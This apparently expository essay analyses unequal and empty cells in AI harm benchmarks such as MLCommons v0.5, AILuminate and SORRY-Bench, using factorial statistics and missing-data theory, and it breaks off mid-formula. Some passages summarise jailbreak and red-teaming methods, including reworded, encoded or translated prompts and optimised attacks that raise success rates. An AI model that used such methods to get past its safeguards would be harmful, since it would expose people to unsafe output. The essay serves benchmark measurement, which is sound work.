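# Empty and unbalanced cells in AI safety benchmarks

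## A harm benchmark as a table of crossed categories

A harm benchmark is a standard test of how often an AI model gives unsafe answers. Its makers write a fixed set of prompts and sort them into hazard categories such as violent crime, hate and self-harm. They send every prompt to the model and pass each response to an evaluator, usually another language model, which labels it safe or unsafe. The score for a category is the percentage of its responses labelled unsafe. Some benchmarks also convert the percentage into a grade for readers who have to buy or approve a model and do not want to study the numbers.

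One such benchmark is AILuminate, from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academic researchers. It covers twelve hazard categories, and MLCommons offers the results as a guide for developers, purchasers and policymakers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records grades of "Very Good" or "Good" for several leading models under ordinary use. Every model in the comparison did worse against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. MLCommons built its jailbreak test on the same twelve hazards, so the two tests differ mostly in how the prompts are worded. A percentage for each hazard doesn't show the effect of that wording.

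The same request can come from different people, in different words and languages, so a benchmark's authors can label each prompt by persona (the kind of user it imitates), style (how the request is worded) and language. In experimental statistics, these properties and the hazard category are called factors, and the values a factor takes are its levels. Malicious and vulnerable are two levels of persona. A cell is one combination of levels, such as hate prompts from a malicious user in English. Crossing two factors gives a rectangular table, for example with hazards as rows and personas as columns. Each further factor adds a dimension and multiplies the number of cells.

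Language is hard to isolate as a factor because changing the language tends to change the prompts too. For its pilot work on Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese, MLCommons develops prompts for local relevance and has native speakers validate them. This is sensible, but it means a gap between an English cell and a Hindi cell may come from the prompts as much as from the model.

### Cells, rates and weights

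Write n_c for the number of prompts in cell c, and p_c for the cell rate, the probability that the model responds unsafely to a prompt from that cell. Nobody observes p_c directly. The usual estimate is the number of unsafe responses in the cell divided by n_c. Any score that averages over cells then has the form

S = Σ w_c p_c, with Σ w_c = 1,

where w_c is the weight of cell c. The familiar percentage is a special case. Dividing all unsafe responses by all responses gives each cell the weight n_c/N, where N is the total number of prompts, so a cell with ten times as many prompts counts ten times as much. Other weights are possible, and they answer other questions.

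A marginal score is the score for one level of one factor, averaged over the levels of the other factors. Examples are the hate score over all personas and the malicious-user score over all hazards. The name comes from the margins of a printed table, where such averages appear.

Two factors interact when the difference between levels of one changes with the level of the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model responds unsafely to 1% of the typical user's prompts and 3% of the malicious user's in one hazard category, and to 2% and 6% in another. The gap between the personas is two percentage points in the first category and four in the second, so persona and hazard interact. But measured as a ratio, the gap is threefold in both categories, so there is no interaction. Whether two factors interact therefore depends on the scale of measurement, which matters when predicting one cell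 from the others.

A crossed design is balanced if every cell holds the same number of prompts, and unbalanced if not. In *Unbalanced Fixed Effects Models*, Khuri also calls a data set unbalanced if some of its cells are empty, meaning they contain no observations.

### The v0.5 table

The MLCommons AI Safety Benchmark v0.5 is a useful example because MLCommons published every prompt and the full table of counts. It was released on 16 April 2024, according to AIwire's *MLCommons Announces AI Safety v0.5 Proof of Concept* (2024), and AILuminate has since replaced it. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) says that the benchmark should not be used to judge the safety of any system, and it does not name the thirteen models tested. AILuminate's official prompts are kept secret so that developers cannot tune their models to the test.

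The v0.5 benchmark has a taxonomy of thirteen hazards and tests for seven of them, all in English. It crosses the seven with three personas. The typical user is an adult who means no harm but may unintentionally raise a dangerous subject. The malicious user wants to hurt others and asks basic questions about how to do it. The vulnerable user is at risk of self-harm and is equally unsophisticated. None of the three uses jailbreaks, and the typical user's prompts are all benign by design. The prompt counts for each cell follow, with the largest hazard category first.

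| Hazard category | Malicious user | Vulnerable user | Typical user | All personas |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hate | 26,530 | NA | 720 | 27,250 |
| Violent crimes | 4,390 | NA | 720 | 5,110 |
| Non-violent crimes | 1,810 | NA | 720 | 2,530 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 1,570 | NA | 720 | 2,290 |
| Sex-related crimes | 1,330 | NA | 720 | 2,050 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 1,330 | NA | 720 | 2,050 |
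| Suicide and self-harm | NA | 1,090 | 720 | 1,810 |
| All hazards | 36,960 | 1,090 | 5,040 | 43,090 |

One cell, hate from a malicious user, holds 62% of the benchmark. Seven of the 21 cells hold nothing. Six of these belong to the vulnerable user, who appears only under suicide and self-harm, and the seventh is the malicious user's cell in that same row. Vidgen and colleagues give a plain reason for the gaps: they did not cross every persona with every hazard. (Whether a given combination makes no sense, or simply has no prompts yet, is a further matter.)

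The counts are lopsided because of how the prompts were built. Human experts wrote 725 sentence fragments, each describing one hazardous activity or viewpoint, such as running an online scam. These were inserted into 32 templates, grouped into 13 types of interaction, so the same fragment produces many prompts. A user may ask how to run the scam, ask whether it is a good idea, announce an intention to do it or mention having once tried. The design was meant to cover the types of interaction thoroughly and to test whether a model's behaviour stays consistent when the wording changes.

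These parts account for most of the counts in the table. There are 24 activity templates. For the typical user, each hazard has 25 activity fragments, which make 600 prompts, and viewpoints add 120, so the typical-user cell in every row is 720. For the malicious user, child sexual exploitation has 50 activity fragments, which make 1,200 prompts. Viewpoints again add 120, and ten extra open-ended requests bring the cell to 1,330.

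Hate has as many malicious-user fragments as child sexual exploitation, 50 activities and 15 viewpoints, and would also have had 1,330 prompts if further templates had not inserted the names of protected groups. These templates multiplied the count by about 25 in eight of the eleven activity types. Adding the names of terrorist groups and actors also increased the number of malicious-user prompts for violent crimes, from about 1,450 to 4,390.

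The largest cell in the benchmark is built from 65 fragments, no more than a cell one-twentieth its size. The extra prompts still have some value, because a model might protect one group and not another, and only prompts that name both would reveal it. But they are variations on a few themes, so n_c overstates how much separate evidence the cell contains.

The interaction types can serve as a third factor, style. Seven hazards, three personas and thirteen types make 273 cells, of which 182 have prompts and 91 are empty. The filled cells each have between 25 and 5,000 prompts.

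AILuminate's cells are much more even. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes two sets of 12,000 prompts, one for practice and one for official grading, each with 1,000 prompts per hazard. MLCommons required its suppliers to spread the prompts evenly over hazards and two personas, naive and knowledgeable, which gives roughly 500 prompts per cell in each set. It encouraged suppliers to label prompts for rhetorical or tactical style but did not require it, so we can't assume the cells would stay even if style were added to the table.

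### From responses to scores

The evaluator for v0.5 was LlamaGuard, a safety filter built on Meta's Llama 2 model. Thirteen models answered all 43,090 prompts, and LlamaGuard flagged 27,045 of the 560,170 responses, or 4.8%, as unsafe. Three trained annotators then checked a sample of 1,320 responses, half of them flagged. By majority vote, they judged 358 of the 660 flagged responses unsafe, as well as 88 of the 660 unflagged ones. The estimated rate in each cell is therefore the rate at which the evaluator calls responses unsafe. This is a serious weakness of v0.5, but it is separate from the problem of unequal cells, because a perfect evaluator would not change the number of prompts in each cell.

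The rates were mostly low. Vidgen and colleagues used the worst result among three open models as the reference for each hazard, and these references range from 0.3% for indiscriminate weapons to 3.0% for sex-related crimes. The weapons row has 2,290 prompts, so 0.3% is about seven responses.

They also found that many models responded unsafely more often to malicious and vulnerable users than to typical ones. This held across most hazards and models but not all, so the gap between personas must vary by hazard or by model, which is an interaction.

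The published score is not broken down by persona, however. Each hazard's score was the share of unsafe responses in its row, graded mainly by comparison with the reference model. A model's overall grade was the worst of its seven hazard grades, so the large number of hate prompts could not outweigh the other hazards. Within a row, though, a persona with many prompts could still outweigh the others. AILuminate also scores each hazard by the share of unsafe responses, and Ghosh and colleagues mention grades by persona only as a possible improvement.

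### What the counts leave open

A row's score is therefore hard to interpret. In the notation above, the typical user has a weight of 720/2,050, or 35%, in the score for child sexual exploitation, 40% in the score for suicide and self-harm, and under 3% in the score for hate. These weights result from how many fragments the experts wrote and how many group names went into the templates, not from an estimate of who uses chatbots. If benign prompts seldom draw an unsafe response, a row with more of them will look safer, and a reader who compares the hate score with another row's cannot tell how much of the difference is due to the model.

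The cells marked NA raise a different problem. LibreTexts' *Unequal Sample Sizes* illustrates it with a deliberately absurd experiment on cholesterol, in which five people eat a low-fat diet and all exercise, while five eat a high-fat diet and none exercise. Cholesterol falls by an average of 25 units in one group and 5 in the other, but there is no way to know whether diet or exercise caused the difference. The malicious and vulnerable users of v0.5 present much the same problem. No hazard category includes both, so any raw difference between them is also a difference between self-harm and the other hazards. Unlike the cholesterol experiment, v0.5 has a common point of comparison, because the typical user appears in all seven rows. How much that column helps depends on what one assumes about interactions between user type and hazard. Lecture notes from the University of South Carolina warn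 that empty cells can make some marginal means impossible to estimate. A vulnerable-user score averaged over seven hazards seems to be a clear case, since only one of the seven cells is observed.

Most readers use a benchmark to compare two models. v0.5 helps by giving every model the same prompts, and therefore the same weights. If one model has a lower unsafe rate in every cell that has prompts, it has the lower average over those cells under any weights. But if one model is safer with malicious users and the other with typical users, their order in the hate row depends almost entirely on the malicious-user prompts, which make up 97% of the row, and a different mix could reverse it. Comparing models across benchmarks is harder. AILuminate's naive and knowledgeable personas are both malicious or vulnerable, and neither is a typical user, so a 2% unsafe rate on hate would be an average over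 different people asking different things in each benchmark.

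## Why some combinations are missing or thin

Vidgen and colleagues left seven cells of the v0.5 table empty, and a reader needs to know whether anyone could send the missing prompts. If nobody could, the cell has no rate and doesn't belong in an average. If people do send such prompts, leaving the cell out amounts to assuming that its unmeasured rate equals the average of the other cells.

### Kinds of gap

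A structural empty cell is one that no prompt could fill, because its levels contradict each other. Clear examples are hard to find. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models refuse unsafe requests and reworded each request in 20 ways, including translating it into Tamil and encoding it in ASCII, a numeric code for English letters and punctuation. A table that crossed language with encoding would have a cell for Tamil prompts in ASCII. ASCII has no Tamil letters, but the cell could still be filled by spelling Tamil in Latin letters. Contradictory definitions produce structural empty cells more reliably. For example, v0.5 defines its typical user as someone who means no harm, so it can't have a typical user who announces a plan to hurt someone.

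A sampling empty cell is one that somebody could fill, but nobody wrote or ran any prompts for it. Xie and colleagues point out that every request in AdvBench, an earlier set of harmful prompts, is an instruction, such as a demand for a bomb-making tutorial, rather than a question. People ask harmful questions too, and earlier work had found that models treat the two forms differently. A model's rate on harmful questions could therefore be measured, and its rate on instructions may be a poor guide to it.

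Sometimes the authors leave a combination out on purpose and announce it. This is a scope exclusion. Ghosh and colleagues exclude expert adversarial users from AILuminate, meaning people who keep adapting their prompts to a model's replies. They also class sexual content and specialised advice as contextual hazards, which are harmful in some applications and harmless in others, and they allow anyone applying the standard to drop a contextual hazard that is irrelevant to their product. (A company that wants an official grade has less freedom, since MLCommons requires it to run all the prompts.)

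A scope exclusion is statistically a sampling empty cell with a stated reason, because somebody could write the excluded prompts. Readers can use the reason to understand what the score covers, but not to infer that the excluded cells resemble the others. Ghosh and colleagues expect an expert attacker to achieve a substantially higher unsafe rate. PRISM Eval, a company that contributed an exploratory study to AILuminate, raised the effectiveness of its attack prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of optimisation. The result is preliminary, but if it is even roughly right, the results in a column for expert users would be very different from those in the two existing columns.

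A thin cell has some prompts, but too few for the intended use of its rate. With ten prompts, an estimated rate can only change in steps of ten percentage points. No fixed number of prompts separates thin from adequate, because a cell that is too thin to support a claim about one hazard may still be useful in an average over forty hazards.

The remaining gaps arise after the prompts are written. A request may time out, the provider's filter may block it, or the model may not support the language. The evaluator can also fail, and if nobody can label the replies, the cell counts as empty no matter how many it holds. Ghosh and colleagues mention that many African languages lack adequate coverage by both models and automatic evaluators.

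### Impossible or merely unwritten

The empty cells of v0.5 are a good test of these definitions. For example, the combination of a vulnerable user and indiscriminate weapons is possible, because nothing in the persona's description rules out such a person asking how to make a toxic gas. They might intend to use it on themselves or be curious for unrelated reasons.

Each prompt can have only one hazard label, so the labeling rule can determine whether a cell is full or nearly empty. If authors assign the label by the user's aim, a request for a poison to use on oneself goes under suicide and self-harm, and the weapons cell loses its most natural prompts. If they assign it by the subject of the request, the same prompt goes under weapons. Such prompts may also be rare in practice, which is a reason to give the weapons cell a small weight but doesn't make it structurally empty.

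The case of a malicious user and self-harm is clearer, because one way to hurt people is to encourage them to kill or starve themselves. Encouraging suicide is a crime in England and Wales. The AILuminate standard, as Ghosh and colleagues describe it, rules out any response that enables, encourages or endorses suicide, self-injury or disordered eating, and does not limit this to harm that users would do to themselves. Yet v0.5 has no prompts for this combination. The vulnerable user's prompts in the same row are a poor substitute, because a model that supports a person in crisis well could still fail to refuse a person who is bullying someone towards suicide.

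MLCommons removed these empty cells in AILuminate by changing the personas, so all 24 combinations of hazard and persona now have prompts. Each new persona includes both malicious and vulnerable users. Naive users ask directly, while knowledgeable users know a little about safety measures and try, for example, to pass as researchers. But the old gaps may persist inside the new cells. A weapons cell with about 500 prompts counts as full even if none come from vulnerable users, and the persona label doesn't show how many do.

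The split may be uneven. Toloka, a data company, wrote prompts for AILuminate, and its *Standardizing AI safety with MLCommons* describes three personas: a normal user with safe intentions, an unskilled malicious user, and a skilled malicious user who tries to jailbreak the model. None of them is vulnerable, and the first is benign, unlike either of AILuminate's personas. It is unclear how these three personas became AILuminate's two. Toloka was one of several suppliers, so AILuminate may still include vulnerable users, but an even count by persona is weak evidence of an even mix of users.

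### How benchmarks fill their tables

People who write harmful prompts tend to choose the same topics. Xie and colleagues used GPT-4 to sort the prompts of ten earlier datasets into 44 categories. Fraud, sexual content, social stereotypes and hacking were heavily overrepresented, while self-harm had about a third as many prompts as fraud. After the researchers pooled the datasets and removed duplicates and poor prompts, many categories still had too few for a balanced benchmark, so they had to write many prompts themselves. Only 26 of their final 440 prompts are identical to one in an earlier dataset.

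SORRY-Bench has the same number of prompts for every combination of category and wording. Each of its 44 categories has ten base prompts, all written as instructions. Each base prompt is also reworded in 20 ways, called linguistic mutations, which include questions, slang, misspellings, persuasion techniques, ciphers and translations. These rewordings add 8,800 prompts. Counting the base version as one more level gives 44 × 21 = 924 cells with ten prompts each.

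SORRY-Bench is balanced only if all the rewordings are treated as levels of one factor. Each mutation changes the base instruction in one respect, so the benchmark has prompts in French and prompts in slang, but none in French slang. Treating language and writing style as separate factors leaves most of their combinations empty. A model that refuses unsafe requests in English slang and in formal French might still comply with them in French slang, and SORRY-Bench has no prompts that would test this.

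*AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) takes its categories from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies, which yielded 314 specific risks. Each risk has between five and ten base prompts, and each prompt was reworded twice, once in an uncommon dialect and once with an appeal to authority. The benchmark has 5,694 prompts, or about 18 per risk and 6 per cell (one risk in one version). (The paper reports 1,873 base prompts, and three versions of each would make 5,619, so the counts do not quite fit a perfectly crossed table.) The 314 risks belong to 45 broader categories, and categories with more risks have more prompts. A table that is nearly even by specific risk therefore becomes uneven when someone reports it by broader category.

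The list of 45 risk categories by Zeng and colleagues also exposes gaps that other benchmarks' own tables cannot show, because those tables have no rows for the missing categories. HarmBench, a benchmark for testing attacks on models, has seven categories of harm, which covered 12 of the 45. HEx-PHI covered 23, and SALAD-Bench, which combines eight earlier benchmarks, covered 32. None of the three covered automated decision-making, such as asking a model to decide who should get a loan, although regulators in the EU, the US and China all mention it. Unusually, the v0.5 taxonomy does show such gaps, because it lists the six hazards that the benchmark does not test.

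Languages are harder to add because someone must translate the prompts or write new ones. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) describes a joint test led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, in which government bodies from several countries translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages, covering five harm categories. An even spread over the 50 language-category cells would put about 120 prompts in each if the 6,000 include the translations, or about 1,200 if they don't.

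The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, also reports emerging evidence that safety training can weaken outside English, particularly in languages with little training data. If so, an English-only benchmark probably lacks some of the cells with the highest rates of unsafe responses. Translated prompts can fill those cells, but the scores can partly reflect how well the automatic evaluator handles the language. In several languages of the joint test, the evaluator's labels differed materially from human experts' judgements, with the largest gaps in Japanese and Telugu.

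MLCommons tried writing prompts from scratch instead. AILuminate's main suppliers could produce Hindi prompts with machine translation and human revision, but they had only a lay understanding of the culture. MLCommons therefore asked Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian organisation, to write Hindi prompts with the help of social workers, psychologists, journalists and researchers. Ghosh and colleagues report 1,000 prompts for hate and 1,000 for sex-related crimes. The project produced none for the other ten hazards. The suppliers could fill the cell for violent crimes in Hindi with translated American requests, but it may still be empty if a Hindi prompt has to be something that a Hindi speaker might plausibly write.

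The table below gives the average number of prompts per cell for these designs. The figure for AILuminate's jailbreak test is based on the 1,200 text prompts MLCommons reports for v0.5 of that benchmark.

| Design | Factors in the table | Cells | Prompts per cell |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| AILuminate v1.0, official set | 12 hazards × 2 personas | 24 | about 500 |
| AILuminate Jailbreak v0.5, text | 12 hazards | 12 | 100 |
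| Native-Hindi study | 2 hazards | 2 | 1,000 |
| SORRY-Bench | 44 categories × 21 wordings | 924 | 10 |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 314 risks × 3 wordings | 942 | about 6 |
| Singapore-led joint test | 5 harm categories × 10 languages | 50 | about 120 or 1,200 |

These averages depend heavily on how finely the prompts are divided. AILuminate's cells look large next to SORRY-Bench's, but Toloka split the twelve hazards into 375 subcategories and crossed them with its three personas, so its 12,000 English prompts average about 11 for each of the 1,125 combinations. The jailbreak test has 100 prompts per hazard, but these cover several families of attack, including role-play, encoding and switching between languages, which leaves a few dozen or fewer for each family within a hazard.

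MLCommons does not make AILuminate's finer counts easy to check. Its 2025 FAQ, which describes v1.1, gives 1,000 official prompts per hazard in both English and French. In June 2026 the MLCommons overview still called the safety benchmark v1.0 and gave totals for each language, with no breakdown by persona. It listed Chinese as supported in one place and as still in development in another. A developer who takes the official test receives a grade report but no log of individual prompts. This protects the test's secrecy but prevents the developer from seeing how many responses failed or in which cells.

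### Responses lost during the run

Whether a failed response matters depends on why it failed. The statistician Donald Rubin set out the standard classification of reasons for missing data in 1976. Let R be 1 if a prompt yields a scored response and 0 otherwise. Let Y record whether the response is, or would have been, unsafe, and let X be the prompt's cell.

Responses are missing completely at random if P(R = 1 | X, Y) is the same for every prompt, as when a server drops one request in fifty regardless of content. They are missing at random if P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1 | X). Losses may then be heavier in some cells than in others, but within a cell they don't depend on whether the response is safe. Responses are missing not at random if the probability depends on Y even within a cell. In benchmarks, this is outcome-dependent missingness, where unsafe responses are more or less likely to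 be lost than safe ones.

Suppose a benchmark has 500 prompts in English and 500 in Tamil, and a model would respond unsafely to 10 of the English prompts and 50 of the Tamil ones. The pooled rate is 6%. If a fault deletes half of the Tamil responses regardless of content, about 25 of the remaining 250 are unsafe, and the pooled rate falls to 35/750, or 4.7%. But the Tamil rate is still about 10%, so weighting the two languages equally brings the overall rate back to about 6%. Now suppose a filter instead removes 25 unsafe Tamil responses and no safe ones. The Tamil rate falls to 25/475, or 5.3%. Reweighting the languages does not correct this error, and nobody could detect it from the remaining responses alone.

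Rubin's categories fit lost responses better than they fit gaps in the design. An author who decides in advance to write no Tamil prompts has not seen any responses, so the omitted data are technically missing at random given the factors. But the repair in the example would not work here, because it relied on the 250 Tamil responses that remained, and an empty cell has no responses.

| Gap | Is there a rate to estimate? | Rubin's category |
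|---|---|---|
| Structural empty cell | No | None applies |
| Sampling empty cell or scope exclusion | Yes | Usually at random given the factors, but no responses remain in the cell |
| Thin cell | Yes | None applies, since nothing has gone missing |
| Timeouts and API errors | Yes | Completely at random, or at random if some cells fail more often |
| Unsupported language | Yes, if the model can reply at all | At random given language, unless the replies that fail differ in safety |
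| Provider's filter | Depends on what the score should describe | Not at random, if the block counts as missing |

The filter row is hard to classify because a blocked response can be a refusal or a missing value. MLCommons defines the system under test as everything between receiving the prompt and returning the reply, including any guardrails. This makes sense for a company buying the whole system, because the user never sees the blocked answer, so the block is a safe response. But someone who plans to run the same model without the filter needs to know what it would have answered. For them, the response is missing because the filter flagged the exchange as dangerous.

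The way a benchmark treats blocked prompts can change a score a great deal. Suppose a filter blocks 50 of 1,000 prompts and the evaluator flags 20 of the other 950 responses. Counting the blocks as refusals gives 2.0%, and dropping them gives 2.1%. Without the filter, the model's rate could be anywhere from 2% to 7%, depending on how it would have responded to the 50 blocked prompts. Dropping those prompts assumes that they are no more dangerous than the rest, but the filter blocked them because they seemed more dangerous.

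Benchmarks also differ in how they score a blank reply. SORRY-Bench (Xie and colleagues) counts any response without substantial content that helps with the request as a refusal, which would include a blank. AIR-Bench (Zeng and colleagues) gives 1 for a refusal, 0 for help with the risky activity and 0.5 for a response that neither engages with the request nor explicitly refuses it. A blank seems to fit the middle score, and the AIR-Bench refusal rate counts only the 1s. The same blank would therefore improve a model's result on SORRY-Bench and worsen it on AIR-Bench. A script that discards errors can also discard refusals by accident, because some providers report a blocked prompt as an error.

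Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) lost 7.5% of their planned responses in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, which is enough to be a concern. They studied whether the instructions given to red-teamers, people or programs that try to provoke harmful output, affect how much harm the red-teamers find. They took instructions from five real exercises and rewrote each for three domains of harm and three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. An AI attacker produced 100 attacks from each version and tried them on five open-weight models, which anyone can download. Of the 22,500 planned responses, 20,812 were valid. Feffer and colleagues attribute the loss of the other 1,688 to "idiosyncratic model response failures".

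The phrase could cover blank replies, garbled text or answers that ran out of space. A long answer full of harmful detail is more likely to hit a length limit than a one-line refusal is, so even a purely technical failure could depend on the outcome. In one replication, Feffer and colleagues tried the original attacks on a proprietary frontier model and kept 4,153 of 4,500 responses, nearly the same rate of loss as before. In another, they used a stronger attacker against four models and had 15,807 valid responses where the same design calls for 18,000, a loss of about 12%. The stronger attacker also succeeded more often. Losses could have risen because unsafe responses fail more often, or because the new attacks were longer or stranger. Counts of failures by cell would help to separate these explanations.

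The main analysis fits a statistical model to the valid responses only. This is safe if whether a response is missing is unrelated to whether the attack succeeded, once the model has accounted for the instructions, domain and target (Rubin's missing-at-random condition). About 17% of valid attacks succeeded, but without that assumption the rate over all planned attacks could be anywhere from 16% to 23%. The gap between the least detailed instructions (18.3%) and those of medium detail (16.1%) would disappear if the missing responses included about 150 more successes at the medium level than at the least detailed level. Each level would be missing around 560 responses if the losses were spread evenly, so such a large imbalance seems unlikely, but the valid responses alone cannot rule it out.

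The study has a larger gap because Feffer and colleagues asked several companies for permission to attack their closed models, received no reply and left those models out. On the five open models, they estimated that changing the domain of harm shifts the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24, and changing the target model by about 1.31. They concluded that the choice of domain matters nearly as much as the choice of model. But this held only without the one frontier model they could access, which was far harder to attack. Adding it as a sixth target raised the estimated factor for changing the model from about 1.31 to about 5.7.

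## What a category score estimates when cells are unequal

Unequal cells affect a score even when no cell is empty and no response is missing. Six of the seven hazard rows in v0.5 contain prompts from both typical and malicious users, so anyone with the responses can estimate the rate in each cell. But there are several reasonable ways to combine the two rates into one score, and the score estimates a different quantity under each.

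### Three estimands

An estimand is the exact quantity behind an estimate, the one that unlimited data would reveal. For hazard h and persona j, let n_hj be the number of prompts and p_hj the cell rate, and let J be the number of personas in the row. A row then has at least three possible estimands:

Pooled score: P_h = Σ_j n_hj p_hj / Σ_j n_hj

Equal-weight score: E_h = (1/J) Σ_j p_hj

Target-weighted score: T_h = Σ_j w_j p_hj, with Σ_j w_j = 1

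The pooled, equal-weight and target-weighted scores each estimate the chance of an unsafe response, but for prompts drawn in different ways. For the pooled score, the prompt is drawn at random from the whole row. For the equal-weight score, a persona is picked first, with each equally likely, and the prompt is then drawn at random from that persona's cell. The target-weighted score uses the same two steps but picks persona j with a stated probability w_j, which might come from usage data or from a judgement about which users matter most.

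The equal-weight and target-weighted scores apply the same weights to every hazard. The pooled score's weights are n_hj divided by the row total, so they change from row to row. This doesn't matter when describing a single row, but it matters a great deal when comparing two.

The pooled score is the right one when a benchmark's prompts are sampled at random from a product's chat logs, because the counts then reflect how often each kind of user turns up and the score estimates the unsafe rate in real traffic. LibreTexts makes a similar argument for studies of existing groups, where unequal samples can mirror unequal populations. But the v0.5 counts come from fragments and templates, and Vidgen and colleagues warn that, because they had no reliable data on AI harms, the prompts may not closely resemble real use.

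### Differences that come from the counts

Suppose a model responds unsafely to 1% of typical-user prompts and 4% of malicious-user prompts, whatever the hazard category. Its pooled score for a row is then 1% + 3% × m, where m is the share of the row's prompts that come from malicious users. The last column of the table uses an invented target mix in which 10% of prompts come from malicious users.

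| Hazard category | Malicious share of prompts | Pooled score | Equal-weight score | Target-weighted score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hate | 97% | 3.9% | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| Violent crimes | 86% | 3.6% | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| Non-violent crimes | 72% | 3.1% | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 69% | 3.1% | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| Sex-related crimes | 65% | 2.9% | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 65% | 2.9% | 2.5% | 1.3% |

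The model treats hate and child sexual exploitation identically, but its pooled score for hate is about a third worse because the hate row has a larger share of malicious prompts. This is confounding by composition. The rows differ in their mix of personas as well as in hazard, so the difference in pooled scores can't be attributed to hazard alone.

The same thing happens in a milder version of LibreTexts' cholesterol experiment. Four of the five people on the low-fat diet exercise, but only one of the five on the high-fat diet does. Cholesterol falls by an average of 26 units in the low-fat group and 4 in the high-fat group, a pooled difference of 22. When each combination of diet and exercise counts equally, the difference is 15.6, so about 6 units of the pooled difference are due to exercise.

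When one cell in a row is much larger than the other, readers can also learn almost nothing about the smaller cell from the pooled score. In the example, the model gives about 1,068 unsafe responses in the hate row, only 7 of them to typical users. A model that failed on all 720 typical-user prompts and on 1.3% of the malicious ones would get the same 3.9%, though nobody expects a model to behave like that.

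The same confounding affects comparisons between personas. Hate makes up 72% of the malicious user's prompts and 14% of the typical user's. Suppose that persona made no difference and that the model was unsafe on 4% of hate prompts and 1% of all others. The pooled rates would be 3.2% for malicious users and 1.4% for typical ones, a difference due entirely to the unequal counts. Vidgen and colleagues found the gap between personas within most hazard categories, which is much stronger evidence of a persona effect than a gap between two pooled scores would have been.

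The hate category holds 63% of the prompts, so it dominates any pooled score for the benchmark. Vidgen and colleagues report an overall reference rate of 1.2% alongside the rates for the seven hazards. This overall rate appears to be pooled, because weighting the seven published rates by prompts gives 1.2%, while their plain average is 1.1%. If so, hate accounts for about 70% of it. Doubling the rate for hate would raise the overall rate to about 2.0%, while doubling the rate for sex-related crimes, the worst category, would raise it only to 1.3%. The overall grade does not depend on this figure, but a reader looking for a one-line summary would probably quote it.

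### Composition and interaction

Confounding by composition is easy to mistake for an interaction because both involve persona and hazard together. An interaction means that the difference between personas in the model's behavior changes with the hazard. Confounding by composition comes from how the benchmark distributes its items across personas and hazards, and it occurs in the table above without any interaction.

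A little algebra separates them. Take two hazards, A and B, whose malicious shares are m_A and m_B. Let g be the gap between the malicious and typical rates, averaged over the two hazards. Let d_T and d_M be the differences between A and B for typical and malicious users, and let m be the average of the two shares. Then

P_A − P_B = (m_A − m_B) g + [(1 − m) d_T + m d_M].

The first term is the effect of composition, and the bracket contains the differences in behaviour. If d_T and d_M are unequal, there is an interaction on the percentage-point scale. For hate and child sexual exploitation in the table, the first term is 0.97 points and the bracket is zero.

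Composition can also hide a real difference. Suppose the model's unsafe rate with malicious users is 3% for hate and 4% for child sexual exploitation, while its rate with typical users is 1% for both. The persona gap is now two points for hate and three for child sexual exploitation, which is an interaction. But the pooled scores are both 2.9%, because composition raises the hate score by 0.81 points relative to the other category and the model's safer behaviour on hate lowers it by the same amount. The equal-weight scores of 2.0% and 2.5% show that the model is safer on hate, but only the cell rates show that the whole difference comes from malicious users.

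Real results probably mix the two, and the published row percentages for v0.5 are not enough to tell how much each contributes.

Reweighting cannot correct for missing data when the outcome affects which data are missing, or for prompts that were chosen by their results. If, in some cells but not others, authors kept only the prompts that had already made a model fail, none of the three scores would give a fair comparison.

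### Yates and the marginal mean

Statisticians encountered this problem earlier in agriculture and psychology. R. A. Fisher's analysis of variance divides the variation in an experiment's results into parts due to each factor, their interactions and chance. This division is unique when the design is balanced, but in an unbalanced design the factors overlap, as persona and hazard do in v0.5, and there is no obvious way to assign the variation they share.

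Smith and Cribbie, in *Factorial ANOVA with unbalanced data*, trace all the methods now in common use for estimating main effects when cells are unequal to a paper Frank Yates published in 1934. A main effect is the difference one factor makes after averaging over the others, such as the difference between hazards averaged over personas.

One of Yates's methods is the method of weighted squares of means, which compares rows by their equal-weight averages. The name is confusing, because the weights apply to the squares and not to the cells. First, one takes the plain average of the cell means in each row, so that every cell counts equally. Rows with thin cells have less reliable averages, so each row then gets a weight

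W_h = J² / Σ_j (1/n_hj),

which is the number of prompts that would make a simple average equally precise, if all prompts were independent and equally variable. Finally, one adds up the squared distances of the row averages from their overall mean, multiplying each by W_h. A large total is evidence that the rows differ. As *Yates's MWSM SS in the General Linear Model* (2017) recounts, statisticians later justified the procedure as a test of whether all the rows' marginal means are equal.

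The weights show what equal weighting costs. For hate, W is about 2,800, although the row has 27,250 prompts. The 720 typical-user prompts supply half of the average, so they limit its precision, and tens of thousands of extra malicious prompts barely help. For child sexual exploitation, W is about 1,870 out of 2,050. (The prompts are not really independent, since many share a fragment, so the true precision is lower in both rows.)

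In 1980 the statisticians Searle, Speed and Milliken proposed the term "population marginal mean" for an average of this kind. SAS calls it a least squares mean and SPSS an estimated marginal mean, names that both suggest a method of calculation. "Population marginal mean" makes it clearer that the quantity exists apart from any sample. A benchmark's equal-weight score is a population marginal mean, so the designers can define it before writing any prompts.

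### Three types of sums of squares

A sum of squares measures how much a factor improves a statistical model's fit, which depends on what else the model includes. The common choices are called Type I, Type II and Type III, labels that come from the statistics package SAS, and Smith and Cribbie match them to three of Yates's methods. The three types test different hypotheses about averages of the cells.

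In a Type I analysis, factors enter the model one at a time. The test for hazard compares the pooled scores if hazard enters first, and is the same as the Type II test if persona enters first.

A Type II analysis measures what hazard adds to a model that already contains persona, leaving out the interaction. It therefore compares hazards within each persona and averages the differences. When there are only two hazards, persona j gets a weight proportional to

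n_1j n_2j / (n_1j + n_2j),

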